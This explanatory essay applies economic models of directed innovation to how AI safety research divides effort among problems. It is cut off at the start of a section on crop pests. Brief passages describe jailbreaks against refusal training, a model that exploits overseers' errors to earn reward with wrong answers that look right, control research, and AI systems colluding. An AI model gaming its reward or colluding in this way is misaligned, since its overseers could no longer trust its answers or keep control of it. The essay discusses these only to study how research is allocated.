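# Why AI safety research follows funding and benchmarks: the evidence from the economics of innovation

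## The question and the terms needed to test it

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Companies, universities, charities and governments fund it, and it covers dozens of separate problems. Economists who study innovation have long asked why inventors work on some problems and not others, and whether those choices serve society well. The same questions apply to safety researchers, who may choose problems because solving them matters most, or because the results are easy to score and the work is easy to fund.

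Some safety problems are easy to score. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, and users look for wordings, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. To measure the problem, a researcher can write a few hundred harmful requests, send them to the model, have a second model mark each reply as a refusal or an answer, and report the percentage answered. A defence that lowers this percentage counts as a result. However, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from the AI company's alignment team, notes that counting non-refusals misses what matters, which is whether the replies give useful help towards real misuse.

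Methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their overseers are much harder to score. Training usually relies on a signal that people can supply, such as a judgement that an answer is correct. Anthropic describes the difficulty using R, the reward that fallible overseers actually give, and R*, the reward they would give if they knew the right answer. A model that can predict the difference, R − R*, can earn more reward by giving wrong answers that look right. Scoring a supervision method directly would require R*, which the overseers lack, so researchers use stand-ins. In one experiment, they trained a strong model, GPT-4, under the supervision of a much weaker one, GPT-2, and could compare the strong model's answers with correct ones that they had held back. This produces a score, but researchers must still judge whether the result carries over to people supervising a superhuman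 system.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute call a research task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it does not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are troublesome because human judgement on them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research has many of these troublesome tasks and that research on AI capabilities has fewer. A capabilities researcher trains a model, tests it, adjusts the training and repeats. A safety researcher cannot put a suspect system where it could do serious harm to see what happens, so has to draw conclusions from honesty tests, probes of the model's internals or experiments on weaker models.

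### Safety research and its main areas

Definitions of AI safety research differ, which changes how much research gets counted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers technical work that makes general-purpose AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and excludes policy research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of research agendas, covers work to prevent large unintended harms from future systems and mostly ignores deliberate misuse. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a count of conference papers, includes misuse along with misalignment, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It classifies discrimination and privacy as AI ethics, and the robustness of narrow systems as reliability. *International AI Safety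 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes systemic risks.

Silva shows how much the choice of definition affects the count of safety papers. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences, using a broad definition that included robustness and verification. Silva could match 1,882 of the papers they called safety. Silva's scheme classifies only 27 percent of these as safety, 31 percent as reliability and 32 percent as general machine learning. A claim that some area makes up a third of safety research is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition produced the total. The narrower definition has an advantage for questions about neglect, because it does not count general improvements in reliability as work on catastrophic risk.

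Alignment research is one part of AI safety research. Casper and Mindermann define alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and add that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. Other safety work assumes that alignment may fail. Control researchers, for example, design monitoring and restrictions that would stop a system from causing a catastrophe even if it tried to. Casper and Mindermann group AI safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society resilient to failures and misuse.

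The main research areas differ in what people do and in how anyone can tell whether it worked:

- Alignment training adjusts a model, usually after its initial training, so that its outputs match what its developers want. Researchers check it by testing behaviour.
- Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. A successful attack is its own evidence.
- Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model. Researchers can alter a component and see whether the output changes as they predicted.
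- Scalable oversight is the search for supervision that keeps working as systems grow more capable, for instance by giving human judges AI assistants or by having AI systems debate each other.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what goals, agency and optimisation are. It yields definitions and proofs, and their bearing on real systems is open to argument.
- Multi-agent safety concerns what happens when many AI systems interact, including collusion and conflict that a test of a single system would not reveal.

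Arb Research estimates how many people work full-time on each research agenda it lists. Its categories are narrower than these areas and do not match them exactly, but the closest ones give a sense of scale as of November 2025.

| Area | Nearest agenda in the review | Estimated full-time staff | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Iterative alignment | More than 500 | Most of the AI industry |
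| Interpretability | Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | None named |
| Red-teaming | Various red-teams | More than 100 | AI companies, UK government, philanthropic and academic grants |
| Scalable oversight | Supervision of strong models by weak ones | 2–20 | Funders of AI companies and of the non-profit EleutherAI |
| Agent foundations | Self-modifying agents that keep their goals | 1–10 | None named |
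| Multi-agent safety | Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 10–15 | Coefficient Giving, Google DeepMind, Cooperative AI Foundation |

These figures are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. The rows cannot be added up, since one person can appear under several agendas. The largest figure also includes teams that prepare commercial models for release, and some of their work is ordinary product work. Even so, imprecision is unlikely to explain a gap between 500 people and ten.

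Most of the larger safety teams are in AI companies. At the five companies that Arb Research profiles (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta), safety staff range from under 1 percent of employees at one company to under 5 percent at another. Outside the companies, researchers work at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, in university groups, and in government bodies such as the AI Security Institute. Philanthropic grants support many of these outside researchers, especially grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb Research's review.

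### Benchmarks and the direction of research

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems or methods. The jailbreak test described above becomes a benchmark once its author publishes the list of requests and the marking rule, and other people report scores on it. Casper and Mindermann observe that developers regularly introduce benchmarks, improve on them, game them and saturate them. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Casper and Mindermann also describe a persistent gap between benchmark scores and reliability on real tasks.

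The most important feature of a benchmark for the choice of problems is that it makes a payoff measurable. A researcher can easily score a result and show it to a funder, an employer or a reviewer who has no time to judge the work in depth. Silva finds automated scoring in 94 percent of published safety papers, against 69 percent of ethics papers. These figures do not establish that scoring influences which problems researchers choose, because a researcher might pick a problem for its importance and look for a metric afterwards.

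The direction of research is how effort is divided among problems, and the amount is the total effort. If E is the total number of researchers and s is the share working on one problem, that problem has s × E researchers, and either factor can change without the other. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20 percent a year, which could happen with no change in direction. A problem's share can also fall while its number of papers rises slightly. On Silva's count, agent foundations went from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 (about six papers) to 0.6 percent in 2025 (about eight papers), because the rest of the field grew much faster.

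Much public argument about AI safety research concerns how much funding it receives. Casper and Mindermann, for instance, write that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and call for more money. They may well be right, but more money doesn't settle the direction of research, since a doubled budget could go entirely to the problems that already have the most researchers.

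### When a problem counts as orphaned

An orphaned problem is one that gets much less effort than its importance and the chance of progress on it would justify. To make this testable, suppose that solving a problem would be worth V, and that ten more researchers would raise the chance of solving it by Δp. The expected gain from adding them is V × Δp. The problem is orphaned if this gain is much larger than it would be for the problems most researchers now work on. The difference must be large because nobody can estimate either quantity precisely, so a small difference could easily be an error.

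A small area is therefore not orphaned merely because it is small. Suppose problem A has 500 researchers and problem B has ten, and that ten more people would raise the chance of solving A by 0.1 percentage points or the chance of solving B by 0.2. If the two problems are equally important, the newcomers should go to B. If solving A would prevent five times as much harm, they should go to A, even though it already has more researchers, because the expected gain there is two and a half times as large. An area can also be small because nobody knows how to begin, in which case Δp is close to zero and more researchers would achieve little.

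Other areas look smaller than they are. Silva finds just 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with something like a weapon or a cyberattack. But that count covers only the main tracks of ten conferences. It leaves out preprints and industry reports, and companies publish much of this work themselves. Arb Research uses a wider range of sources and estimates that more than 100 full-time staff work on capability evaluations in general, though it acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind on which someone can already write a paper. Both sources probably understate effort on the problems that may be neglected, because they will hardly capture people thinking about a problem that nobody has yet stated clearly.

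A crowded research area can contain an orphaned problem. Many researchers study jailbreaks, but Anthropic still asks for benchmarks that measure the realistic harm from a successful attack and how likely ordinary users are to find one.

The greatest obstacle is that V and Δp are imprecise. Bowkis and colleagues list deciding how to divide resources between research directions as one of the tasks on which human judgement is systematically unreliable, and point out that whole scientific fields have spent great effort on hypotheses that led nowhere. Expert opinion about neglected problems is therefore weak evidence on its own. Economists have an advantage when they study older fields such as medicine and agriculture, because they can look back and see what the neglected work turned out to be worth.

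### Three claims and a rival explanation

The view that safety research follows funding and benchmarks, and suffers for it, combines three claims. Each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that researchers' effort responds to funding and benchmarks. To support it, we need evidence that researchers changed what they worked on because a grant, a job or a benchmark appeared. A correlation is not enough, because funders also put money into topics that researchers already find exciting, and people build benchmarks for problems that are already popular.

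Such a response would not be a fault in itself. If funders pay most for the problems where V × Δp is highest, researchers who follow the money will work on the right problems. The claim of misallocation is that the division of effort differs from what importance and tractability (the chance of progress for a given effort) would justify. Showing this requires estimates of both that do not simply reflect where the money already goes.

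The final claim is that the misallocation does harm which a remedy could reduce. This could be false even if effort is in the wrong place, because the loss might be small or the remedy might cost more than it saves. A prize for scalable oversight, for example, would need a rule for deciding who had won. If that rule rewarded whatever is easy to score, the prize would spend more money and reproduce the original problem.

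The rival explanation is that researchers rightly go where progress is possible, and crowd into measurable problems because measurement shows them whether an idea works. Anthropic says a central challenge is finding concrete technical work that can be done today against catastrophic risks, and reports that AI researchers who want to help often struggle to find it. That sounds more like a shortage of workable problems than a shortage of pay. Bowkis and colleagues, who worry about proxies, still agree that science corrects its mistakes best in fields like physics, where hypotheses are easy to test. Measurable work also seems to have brought results. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post on trends in the field, finds that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures including compliance with their developers' written specifications.

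According to the same post, this improvement is too slow for the rising stakes, and Anthropic describes current measures of alignment as relatively surface-level. Gains on measured problems also don't show what the same researchers would have achieved on unmeasured ones. So even if the rival explanation is right about why researchers choose the problems they do, some important problems may still have too few people working on them.

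The two accounts are hard to tell apart when researchers crowd around a new benchmark, because the benchmark makes a problem both more rewarding and more tractable. A change in funding is a cleaner test. If a funder raises the reward for a topic that has become no easier, and researchers move there, tractability cannot explain the move. The work they then produce is evidence about misallocation. Useful results would suggest that the topic had too few researchers, while many papers of little value would suggest that researchers had been right to stay away.

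## Theory: how rewards steer research

If researchers follow rewards, a higher reward for one problem should draw people away from others. Directed technical change is the branch of economics that explains the direction of research by the rewards and costs of working on each problem. Its models can be used to work out how many people would move and whether the move would do good. Economists developed these models for industries with inventors, customers and prices. Much safety research has no customers and no price, so whether the models apply to it depends on the role that customers and prices play in them.

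### From Hicks to Acemoglu

The idea goes back to the British economist John Hicks. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), he wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs such as labour and capital is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind". He meant invention that uses less of whichever input has become more expensive. When wages rise, for example, inventors should look for machines that do the work of people.

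Charles Kennedy, Paul Samuelson and others tried to turn this idea into a formal model in the 1960s. Kennedy introduced the innovation possibilities frontier, a curve that shows how much progress in one kind of technology a firm must give up to get faster progress in another. Acemoglu (2014) explains in *Localized and Biased Technologies* that the difficulty was to say which point on the curve a firm would choose. The models assumed that firms chose the point that cut their current costs fastest. Assuming that firms maximise profit over time would have been more natural, but it did not work. If doubling labour and machinery doubles a firm's output, then doubling labour, machinery and technology together more than doubles it. A firm that takes market prices as given would therefore always gain by growing, so it has no best plan.

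The solution came from growth models of around 1990, in which inventors own their inventions and sell them at a monopoly price. In the late 1990s, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Michael Kiley each extended these models by letting inventors choose what to invent. In the extended models, producers take technology as given, and a separate group of inventors develops whatever earns the most.

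*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) separates two opposing effects on which workers new technology favours. The price effect favours scarce workers, because the goods they make are expensive and it is therefore profitable to invent for them. Under the market size effect, inventors favour larger groups of workers because an invention for them sells more copies. Acemoglu wanted to explain why new technology had favoured educated workers while their number was growing fast, when on a simple reading of Hicks it should favour workers in short supply.

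The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which effect is stronger. It is the percentage by which the relative use of two inputs falls when their relative price rises by 1 percent. If the number of people who work with one kind of technology doubles, the relative profit from inventing for them changes by a factor of 2^((σ−1)/σ) before inventors respond. This profit rises by about a quarter when σ = 1.5, because buyers can easily switch to what the larger group produces, but halves when σ = 0.5.

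### A model with two sectors

Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, uses this framework to ask whether markets get the direction of research right. His economy has two sectors, such as clean and dirty energy, or preventive and curative medicine. The total number of scientists is fixed, so anyone who joins one sector has to leave the other. For each sector, the model contains:

- N, the stock of inventions, which measures how advanced the sector's technology is
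- π, the profit that one invention earns for its inventor
- η, how productive research in the sector is

Two further quantities, σ and δ, apply to both sectors. The second, δ, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures path dependence, the tendency of past progress in an area to make further work there easier. When δ is 0, past progress has no effect. When δ is 0.3, scientists in a sector with twice as many inventions as the other are about 1.23 times as productive.

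Scientists compare what they would earn in each sector, and they stop moving when the two amounts are equal:

η₁ × N₁^δ × π₁ = η₂ × N₂^δ × π₂

If the right-hand side were larger, scientists would leave sector 1 for sector 2. Their inventions would expand sector 2's output and lower its price, so each invention there would earn less. Relative profit π₂/π₁ falls in proportion to n^(−1/σ), where n is the ratio N₂/N₁. With σ = 1.5, doubling n cuts relative profit to about 63 percent of what it was. Path dependence partly offsets this by multiplying productivity by the 1.23 given above. The two effects together make sector 2 about 22 percent less attractive than before, so the movement eventually stops.

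To find where it stops, let A be the relative return to working in sector 2 when both sectors have equally advanced technology. At any other ratio, the relative return is A × n^(δ − 1/σ). Setting this equal to 1 gives:

n = A^(σ/(1−δσ))

The exponent measures how strongly the direction of research responds to rewards. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 0.3 it is about 2.7, so a 10 percent rise in the relative reward for sector 2 raises its relative technology by about 30 percent. When inventions in the two sectors are close substitutes, or past progress helps later research a great deal, small differences in reward have large effects.

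### Comparing the actual mix with the best one

A strong response to rewards does good if the rewards reflect social value. To see what happens when they don't, Acemoglu compares the market outcome with the choice of an imaginary planner who can assign scientists to sectors but can't change prices or taxes. He finds two reasons the planner would choose differently. One is an externality, a benefit or harm to others that the person choosing what to work on is not paid or charged for. The other is a difference between sectors in markups, the margins that sellers charge above cost. Inventors collect these markups, so too many inventors go to the sector where they are higher.

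If markups are equal, the ratio of the socially best technology mix to the actual one is:

[(1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1−δσ))

Here τ is the harm a sector's technology does to others, relative to what it adds to output. It is negative when the technology benefits others. The exponent is the same as before, so whatever makes research more responsive to rewards also magnifies the damage from wrong rewards.

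Suppose that markups and η are equal in both sectors and σ is 1.5. Suppose also that inventions in sector 1 earn what they are worth to society, while those in sector 2 are worth twice what they earn. Then τ₁ is 0, τ₂ is −1, and the bracket equals 2. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the model. The last column assumes that the market divides 100 scientists evenly.

| Path dependence δ | Exponent | Best technology ratio, as a multiple of the actual one | Best ratio of scientists, as a multiple of the actual one | Scientists the planner would put in sector 2 |
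|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 74 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 79 |
| 0.6 | 15 | about 33,000 | 64 | 98 |

With δ = 0.3, the technology ratio should be 6.6 times higher but the ratio of scientists only 3.8 times higher. The ratio of scientists rises less because each scientist who moves to sector 2 makes the others there more productive, so it takes fewer people to change the technology. For questions about staffing, the ratio of scientists is the more useful figure. The last row is useful only for showing how unstable the results become as δσ gets close to 1. The formula holds τ constant, although in the full model τ changes somewhat with prices.

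The same arithmetic is a reason not to read too much into differences in staff numbers. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 0.3, rewards that differ by a factor of about eight would be enough to produce a 50-to-1 split, like the one Arb Research estimates between alignment training and some small agendas. We can't judge from the head count whether the split is wrong, because that depends on whether the larger area is also eight times as valuable.

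Externalities are common in research. In their handbook chapter *Innovation*, Bryan and Williams point out that later inventions build on today's ideas, and that no patent is strong enough to let an inventor charge for inspiration. They also report estimates that research brings society at least twice what it brings the firms that pay for it. However, these findings mainly concern the amount of research. If social value were twice the reward for every problem, the bracket in the formula would equal 1, and the direction of research would be right even though there was too little of it.

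The argument that AI safety is underfunded because its benefits go to everyone does not by itself show that research is going in the wrong direction. That would require evidence that the gap is larger for some safety problems than for others, which is plausible. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse harmful requests protects its own product and reputation, but if it found a way to stop AI systems owned by different firms from colluding, it would share most of the benefit with its competitors and the public.

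### When everyone ends up in one sector

The formulas above hold only when δσ is below 1. When a sector gets ahead, its past progress makes further work there easier, with strength δ, but the falling price of its output makes inventions less profitable, with strength 1/σ. If δ is smaller than 1/σ, the price effect is stronger and scientists work in both sectors. If δ is larger, so that δσ exceeds 1, every scientist who joins the leading sector makes it more attractive to the next one. With σ = 1.5, this happens when δ exceeds 0.67.

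In the *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu proves this by considering one scientist's choice to move to sector 1 when everyone works in sector 2. Sector 1 produces very little, so an invention there would be extremely profitable. But with no colleagues or earlier work to build on, the scientist would hardly invent anything. The scientist moves if δσ is below 1, because the high profit outweighs the low productivity. If δσ is above 1, the low productivity outweighs the high profit and nobody moves. By the same reasoning, nobody would leave sector 1 in this case if everyone worked there.

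In a version of the model that runs over time, which of the two outcomes occurs depends on history. Above the threshold, the economy ends up with progress in only one sector from almost any starting point. Below it, all scientists go to the sector that has fallen behind until it catches up. Acemoglu estimates that δσ is below 1 for automation, medicine and cars.

When δσ is above 1, the planner also puts every scientist in one sector, because splitting them up would lose the gains from working on the same thing. But the planner picks the better sector, whereas the market can get stuck in either. So even extreme concentration does not prove misallocation without evidence that researchers settled on the wrong problem.

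### Applying the model to safety research

Most parts of the model have a rough equivalent in safety research:

| In the model | In safety research |
|---|---|
| Stock of inventions, N | Methods, results and software for a problem |
| Profit from an invention, π | Grants, jobs, citations and usefulness to AI companies |
| Research productivity, η | Tractability |
| Path dependence, δ | Help from existing code, benchmarks, supervisors and reviewers |
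| Market size | How many people or companies can use the result now |
| Externality, τ | Harm avoided for people who do not pay for the research |
| Price fall in a crowded sector, governed by σ | No clear equivalent |

Market size probably matters most for work that AI companies can use. Every company that sells a chatbot can use a better way to prevent harmful replies, but a theory of how future systems might change their own goals has no customers yet, even if it turns out to be important later. Path dependence also favors established areas. A student who joins one finds a supervisor, working code, a benchmark and reviewers who understand the question. Someone entering a new area would have to create these or do without them.

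The price fall is the most serious omission, because falling prices drive scientists out of a crowded sector. If a hundred groups have already published defences against jailbreaks, no market price drops to make the next defence less rewarding. Grant budgets and benchmarks may partly replace this effect, since a fixed budget leaves less for each applicant as more people apply, and a saturated benchmark leaves no improvements to publish. But crowding can also increase rewards. A large subfield has more people to cite a paper and more teams to hire its author, and a funder may see the activity as a reason to spend more.

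If rewards did not fall at all with crowding, 1/σ would be zero, and even slight path dependence would draw every researcher into a single problem. This has not happened, since Arb Research lists dozens of active agendas. Either something reduces the rewards in crowded areas, or researchers also choose for other reasons. The second is probably at least part of the explanation. The scientists in Acemoglu's model are interchangeable and go wherever they earn most, but real researchers differ in their skills and beliefs, and some will work on agent foundations for little money because they think it matters.

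The number of safety researchers isn't fixed either. A new grant programme can attract people from other parts of computer science, so a popular problem may gain researchers without taking any from a neglected one. In that case the loss is smaller than the model implies.

The model is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of an effect, for instance that higher pay for one topic will increase its share, but not a reliable source of numbers. Economists can estimate σ in energy or medicine from changes in prices and market size, and can roughly estimate τ from the damage done by carbon emissions, but a reduced chance of catastrophe has no comparable price.

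### Prestige and fads

Researchers also work for reputation, which Acemoglu says may distort research. A research community may value some breakthroughs more than others because they seem exciting or help build a career. His example is AI, where he thinks the prestige of matching human performance has drawn researchers towards automating tasks and away from tools that help people do them.

Acemoglu does not try to measure the effect of fads. Externalities and markups can in principle be calculated without knowing which technology will succeed. But calling a popular topic a fad requires judging that an untried alternative would have done better, and enthusiasm for a fad looks much like enthusiasm for a promising field. He accepts that governments could be worse than markets at making such judgements, which is one reason he concentrates on distortions that governments can measure.

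He does suggest how prestige could enter the model. One sector might offer more opportunity to build a reputation, which raises its π. Scientists might also be wrong about η. If they believe research in sector 2 is half as productive as it is, they will avoid it exactly as much as if it paid half its social value. An observer who sees only where scientists work could not tell whether they underestimate sector 2's productivity, would be paid less than the social value of their work there, or correctly believe that sector 2 is hard.

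This gap in the theory is important for safety research because much of the reward for safety work outside companies consists of reputation, and many disagreements about priorities are disagreements about η. One person may avoid agent foundations because it won't lead to a job and another because they expect it to fail, and applying the model requires knowing how many people have each reason.

### When funders can measure only some of the work

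In Acemoglu's model, rewards differ from social value because of markups and externalities. Rewards can also differ from it because the person who pays can't see all the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this problem for workers who have several tasks. They begin with the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests did not cover.

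In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and effort on one makes effort on the other more or less costly. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus based on a noisy measure of performance. Suppose that the employer can measure task 1 and can't measure task 2 at all. The best bonus for task 1 then depends on:

B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2, and k is the amount of effort on task 2 that each extra unit of effort on task 1 displaces. For example, if B₁ is 1, B₂ is 1.5 and k is 0.8, then B₁ − kB₂ is −0.2. The employer would do better to discourage task 1 than to reward it, even though the task is useful and easy to measure. Noise in the measure and the worker's dislike of risk reduce any positive bonus further.

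Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can check whether the work is finished on time, but can't measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and an hour on either task takes the builder the same effort, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. With any bonus, the builder would earn more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on care, and so would spend every hour on speed. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favour either and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. This assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus because they don't mind doing it.

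A funder who renews grants based on benchmark scores can draw researchers' time away from work that has no benchmark, even if the scores are accurate and improving them is useful. A new benchmark for one problem can therefore reduce effort on another, even when nothing about the second problem has changed. Acemoglu's model also allows for this, but Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can happen with a single funder who values both problems correctly.

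How much harm this does depends on k. If the two kinds of work help each other, k is negative, and rewarding the measurable task also increases effort on the other one. For example, safety researchers who spend a year attacking models for a benchmark may learn things about model behaviour that later help them design better supervision. The result for the builder is also too extreme for most researchers, because it assumes a worker with no preference between tasks. Someone who cares about scalable oversight will not drop it entirely for a bonus on another task.

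Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put tasks that are easy to measure into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another, with weak incentives. They cite some evidence for the general theory from the electronics industry, where firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when individual performance was hard to measure. Because this evidence is about how companies organise sales, it is only indirect evidence about scientists.

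### Races towards quick problems

Even if funders could measure everything and pay researchers exactly what their results are worth, competition could still lead researchers to crowd into the wrong problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show this in *On the Direction of Innovation*, using a model where a fixed number of researchers choose between open problems and share the expected reward for solving them.

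Rewards can draw researchers to the same problem even when they would produce more by splitting up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two researchers can each work on problem H, worth 2, or problem L, worth 1. One person working alone on either problem has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Two people working on the same problem have a combined chance of 70 percent, because they partly duplicate each other's efforts. If both choose H, each can expect half of 70 percent of 2, which is 0.7. Moving to L would bring only 0.5, so both stay. Their total expected value is then 1.4, but it would be 1.5 if they split up. The second researcher on H expects 0.7 but adds only 0.4 to the total, and the other 0.3 comes out of the first researcher's expected reward.

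Hopenhayn and Squintani extend this to many problems and find that too many researchers work on what they call hot ones. A problem can be hot because it is valuable or easy. If all problems were equally valuable, too many people would choose the easy ones. In an illustrative calculation, the best allocation produces up to about 20 percent more value than the competitive one. The loss can be much larger over time, partly because switching problems uses up resources, and researchers have to switch whenever a rival solves their problem first. Patents do not help, since they give people rights over solutions but not over open problems.

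This weakens the rival explanation described earlier, that safety researchers rightly go where progress is possible. Researchers can be right about which problems are tractable, and too many of them can still work on those problems. However, the result depends on teams duplicating each other's work. If adding a second team nearly doubles the chance of solving a problem, little is lost by having both work on it. The result also assumes that the first team to succeed takes the reward, which fits patents better than safety research, where later papers on the same question can still be useful and earn citations. In safety research, the assumption fits best when several groups rush to be first with an obvious experiment on a newly released model.

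More money can make such races worse. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, give the example of a vaccine worth 10 and a treatment worth 6 during an epidemic. Once firms have developed either one, the other is worth half as much. Developing the vaccine first produces a total of 13, and developing the treatment first produces 11. But suppose the treatment is twice as quick to find. In a field with many competitors, a firm has little chance of winning the second race, so it concentrates on winning the first and pursues the treatment, which offers better odds.

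The incentive to race grows in proportion to the number of competitors. When a field becomes more lucrative, more firms enter, research speeds up, and effort shifts towards the quick project. A planner with that many firms would shift effort away from the quick project, because both inventions would come soon anyway and there would be less reason to put the quick one first.

Bryan and colleagues fitted this model to data on drug development in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They estimate that 74 percent more firms would have worked on vaccines under a planner. Only 10.2 percent of that gap would have remained if firms had earned the full social value of their inventions. On these figures, racing did some harm, but the low return on vaccines relative to their social value did far more. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what firms would otherwise have done,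 so it is weaker evidence than an observed change in behaviour.

In AI safety, the treatment might correspond to a filter that blocks most dangerous replies, and the vaccine to a training method that removes the underlying problem. Once the filter exists, companies may see less need for the training method. If so, a large new fund for "safety" in general could lead to more filters and delay the training method, even while increasing total effort.

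A funder would find this difficult to correct. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) find that firms may race towards easy projects of low value, but may also choose difficult projects because they can keep more of the proceeds. A policy that simply favours harder research could therefore make things worse. Bryan and Lemus conclude that an effective policy must account for inventions that firms could have made but did not. Patents and prizes usually reward only inventions that were made, and in an earlier abstract of the paper (reproduced on the blog Marginal Revolution, 2017), they warn that such policies may do worse than no policy. To set the right rewards, a funder of safety research would need to estimate the value of work that nobody has done.

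## Studies of agricultural research

In agriculture, economists can estimate roughly what undone research would be worth, because agronomists can measure the crops lost to a pest that no laboratory studies. Agricultural research is the closest well-studied parallel to AI safety research in other ways too. Companies, governments and charities all fund it, and much of it aims to raise crop yields, which are easy to measure. Crops, soils and pests also differ from place to place, so economists can compare places where inventors expected a large reward with places where they expected little.

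### Hybrid corn

Breeders produce hybrid corn by inbreeding separate lines for several years and then crossing them. Some crosses yield much more than ordinary corn. American farmers began to plant hybrids on a commercial scale in the early 1930s, but those in Alabama started more than a decade after those in Iowa. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) set out to explain such differences between regions.

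Part of the explanation is that a hybrid bred for Iowa may do badly in Alabama, where the growing season and insects are different. Breeders had to repeat the work for each locality, and good hybrids for the South did not exist until the mid-1940s. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) dates the arrival of hybrids in a district by the year when farmers first planted them on 10 percent of their corn land. This was 1936 in parts of Iowa and after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia. The order in which districts reached 10 percent closely matches the order in which hybrids first clearly beat ordinary corn in local tests (the rank correlation is 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that the late dates were not simply due to farmers' hesitation.

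Seed companies introduced hybrid corn first where they expected the most profit. The main scientific advance came from Connecticut, but commercial breeding began in the Midwest, where farmers bought the most corn seed. Hybrids generally arrived later in districts where corn took up a smaller share of the farmland. The rank correlation between corn's share and the timing of arrival was 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast, where private seed companies faced obstacles and public research started late.

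Public research also affected which regions got hybrids first. State experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began working on hybrids early and contributed far more than expected given the importance of corn in those states. This helps explain why hybrids spread north faster than south.

These patterns support the claim that research effort responds to rewards, but the evidence is not perfect. The districts that got hybrids early were more profitable, but they also tended to be easier to serve because breeders could reuse lines from the Corn Belt there.

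Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so land producing 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10 bushels, while land producing 20 bushels gained only 3 or 4. A planner who wanted as much corn as possible would also have started in Iowa, so the study is not evidence of misallocation. But a planner might have started elsewhere if helping poor farmers mattered most, and Griliches warned that innovation of this kind could widen the gap between rich and poor regions.

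Sutch's *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* later questioned part of this account, arguing that the droughts of 1934 and 1936 led farmers who had held back to adopt the seed. If he is right, the droughts change the explanation of why farmers bought the seed more than the explanation of where companies chose to breed it.

### Land and labour in Japan and the United States

Hayami and Ruttan (1971), in *Induced Innovation and Agricultural Development*, propose that prices influence research at public experiment stations, even though these stations don't seek profit as seed companies do. When land becomes expensive, farmers look for ways to grow more on each hectare and press public researchers to develop them. Scientists may respond without looking at prices, motivated only by recognition, as long as their institutions reward them for solving problems that matter to farmers.

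Hayami and Ruttan expect this to work best where farmers have effective local associations and research is decentralised. In the United States, each state's experiment station saw part of its job as keeping local farmers competitive with those in other states. Research will go in a socially useful direction only if prices also reflect real scarcity.

Japan had little land for each farm worker and the United States had plenty, but farm output grew fast in both. Hayami and Ruttan, in *Factor Prices and Technical Change in Agricultural Development*, argue that between 1880 and 1960 each country developed technology that saved its scarce resource, which was land in Japan and labor in the United States. Japan mainly developed biological improvements that raised the yield of the land, while the United States mainly developed machines that let one person farm more of it.

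If fertiliser becomes cheaper, farmers who grow traditional varieties have little reason to use much more of it, because extra fertiliser raises the yields of these varieties only slightly. Farmers get the full benefit of the lower price only once breeders respond too, by supplying varieties whose yields rise much more with fertiliser.

The comparison fits the theory but does not rule out other explanations, because it covers only two countries, and Japan and the United States differed in many ways besides land and labour. Hayami and Ruttan accept that some new farm technology came from general scientific progress and had little to do with scarcity.

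### Pests in rich and poor countries

The strongest evidence concerns crop pests, which here include insects, fungi, bacteria, viruses and parasitic plants. In *Inappropriate Technology*, Moscona and Sastry (2025) ask whether inventors focus on the growing conditions of rich countries and, if so, how much farmers elsewhere lose.

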